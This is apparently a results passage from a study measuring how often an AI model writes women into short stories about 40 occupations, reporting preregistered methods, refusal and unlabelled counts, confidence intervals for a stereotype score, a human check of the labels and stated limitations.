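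> From 2 to 6 November 2026, we asked Model X (version 3.1, temperature 1, no system prompt) for short stories about people in 40 jobs. We used ten wordings and sent each one ten times per job, each time in a new session. Before generating any text, we chose the jobs (20 with a female majority and 20 with a male majority in US labour statistics), the wordings, the labelling rule and the main outcome, which was the average share of women. Of the 4,000 requests, the model refused 60, and another 100 produced stories that did not indicate the person's gender. In the remaining 3,840 stories, the share of women averaged 62% over the 40 jobs. The 95% interval is 61% to 63% for these jobs and wordings, and 55% to 69% for similar jobs and wordings (bootstrap over wordings and over jobs within each group of 20). Women averaged 88% in the female-majority jobs and 36% in the male-majority jobs. This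 gives a stereotype score of 0.52, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.65 for similar jobs and wordings. For single jobs, the 95% Wilson intervals were entirely above 50% for 23 jobs, entirely below 50% for 12, and included 50% for five. These intervals apply only to our ten wordings, and we did not adjust them for the number of jobs. Two readers, who did not see the software's labels, checked a random sample of 400 labelled stories and counted 248 women and 152 men. The software had mislabelled three of the women and two of the men, and correcting for such errors changes the average share by less than half a percentage point. We tested one version of one model in English, so the intervals do not cover later updates or a newly trained model. The online supplement contains every prompt, story and label, and the counts for each job and wording.
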